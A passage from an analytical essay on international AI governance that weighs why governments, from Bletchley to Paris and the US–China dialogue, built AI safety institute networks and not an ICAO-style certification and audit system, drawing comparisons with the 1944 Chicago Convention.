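On 10 November Bessent said Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports. Exchanging methods would bring them closer to aviation's approach than the incident channel does, since regulators have to understand each other's tests before they can rely on the results. But Trump had said in September he was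 reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI.

The talks were still due on 17 November, according to EconoTimes. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) announced a discussion on 23 November about how the two countries were moving forward with the dialogue and the channel, but does not confirm that the dialogue had met. As of early December, it remains unclear whether the promised meeting took place.

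### Why governments took so little

Perhaps there was nothing to certify, since in 2023 hardly any country had a regulator for frontier AI that an international body could audit. The signatories at Bletchley put "developing relevant public sector capability" on their agenda, which suggests they knew they lacked it. A 2024 UN report also found that 118 countries belonged to none of the significant recent initiatives on governing AI, according to UN News text kept by Longterm Wiki. These gaps explain why governments did not start auditing one another in 2023, but not why they didn't plan to, since a scheme like the proposed International AI Organization would be meant to make countries build regulators.

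The lack of standards is a stronger explanation. At Bletchley, governments acknowledged that the capabilities behind the risks were "not fully understood" and hard to predict. In Seoul, ministers gave themselves nine months to define severe risk, but the Paris statement includes no result from that work. Still, governments can create a body to write standards before any exist. The Chicago Convention listed subjects for standards in 1944, and ICAO adopted the first standards in 1948.

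American opposition clearly mattered later. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said the Trump administration totally rejected global governance of AI. The American vote against the UN panel fits the same pattern. But the Bletchley and Seoul documents, which the Biden administration signed, contain no binding rules either. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the Paris statement, but Britain objected partly because the text was too weak. Its government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security.

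Another possible explanation is the absence of a disaster. American pilots got a national reporting system after the TWA 514 crash, and ICAO's audits followed a rise in accidents. AI had caused nothing comparable by 2025. The timing of the US–China agreement gives this explanation some support, because it came two months after the Hugging Face breach. But the two countries had begun talking about AI well before then, and they had trade reasons to continue. Showing that the breach brought about the agreement would take evidence from inside the negotiations. Even if it did, the agreement created a hotline rather than a regulator.

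The Seoul documents show most directly that governments preferred a network of AI safety institutes. Leaders wanted the institutes to share information about models and develop tests together. Ministers planned to exchange evaluation data and write testing guidelines. This approach appealed to governments in 2024 because scientists could begin work without a treaty and no country had to accept another's decisions. The institutes could eventually produce the common tests that certification needs, so the network may be a first step towards an aviation-style system rather than an alternative to one. However, most institutes cannot stop a release, and a government can change its institute's priorities at any time.

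Governments did not choose the aviation model even when they wrote a treaty on AI, which is a stronger instrument than a summit declaration. The Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its members must report on how they carry it out, but nobody certifies their regulators. Summit declarations may be the wrong place to look for the aviation model, because delegates have a couple of days together and want a text that dozens of governments can sign. The G7 openly presented its code as a stopgap, offering guidance to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches".

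On balance, the lack of standards and the preference for institutes best explain the 2023 and 2024 documents, because the signatories wrote both into the texts. American resistance explains more of what happened in 2025 and 2026.

### What was different in 1944

When delegates met in Chicago, an airline could not fly abroad without permission from every country on the route, so governments had a commercial reason to accept common rules in return for access to foreign airports. AI negotiators do not have this practical problem.

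AI companies can already sell their models over the internet in most of the world without a government certificate. International recognition would save them some repeated paperwork where national rules exist, but it would rarely open a closed market. The aviation bargain would become attractive to them only if large markets first required approval and then waived it for models from countries with adequate oversight. The EU's AI Act could lead to such a requirement, although it does not now require developers of general-purpose models to get a licence before release.

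The Chicago delegates also kept safety separate from their commercial disputes. Britain wanted an international authority to control how much airlines flew, and the United States wanted more open competition. The delegates failed to settle this in the convention and left routes largely to later agreements between pairs of countries, but they still agreed on common technical rules. An airliner's safety equipment gave neither side much advantage over the other. Safety is harder to separate from rivalry between countries in AI, because a test for dangerous hacking ability may reveal how good a rival's model is at hacking, which a military wants to know.

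When countries signed the Chicago Convention in 1944, they had more than two decades of experience with international flying and earlier aviation treaties, and many already licensed pilots and inspected aircraft. Even so, ICAO did not begin auditing states until 1999. On the same timetable, a general AI agreement reached in the 2020s would lead to audits around 2080.

### What the silence cannot show

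The declarations do not establish that governments considered the aviation model and rejected it. The final text would be the same whether a delegation suggested an ICAO for AI and met objections, officials thought the idea premature and kept it for later, or nobody raised it.

Trager and colleagues had published their proposal more than two months before Bletchley, so the idea was available. But officials who draft a communiqué may never encounter an idea that is common among researchers.

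Published drafts don't settle the matter. The Paris text that the Council of the EU circulated on 7 February 2025 still had "XX" in place of the number of countries, but the cover note described only a minor change to the title since the previous version, so negotiators had probably dropped any ambitious proposals by then. A June 2024 draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) already listed international governance of AI among its five objectives, which shows only that governments wanted some kind of cooperation.

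The views of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI are a better guide to how people close to the process were thinking. In its final report, in September 2024, it said governments might need a stronger institution with powers to monitor and enforce if the risks became more serious, but it did not recommend creating one yet. This suggests the idea was postponed rather than rejected. However, the advisers were not negotiating for governments, and an agency with enforcement powers would be much stronger than ICAO.

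Similarities between the declarations and aviation are equally hard to interpret. The Hiroshima code's request for incident reports may come partly from aviation, but hospitals, nuclear operators and cybersecurity teams also report incidents, and the code cites none of these fields as its source. Researchers would need early drafts of the declarations, or interviews with the officials who wrote them, to find out what governments took from aviation.
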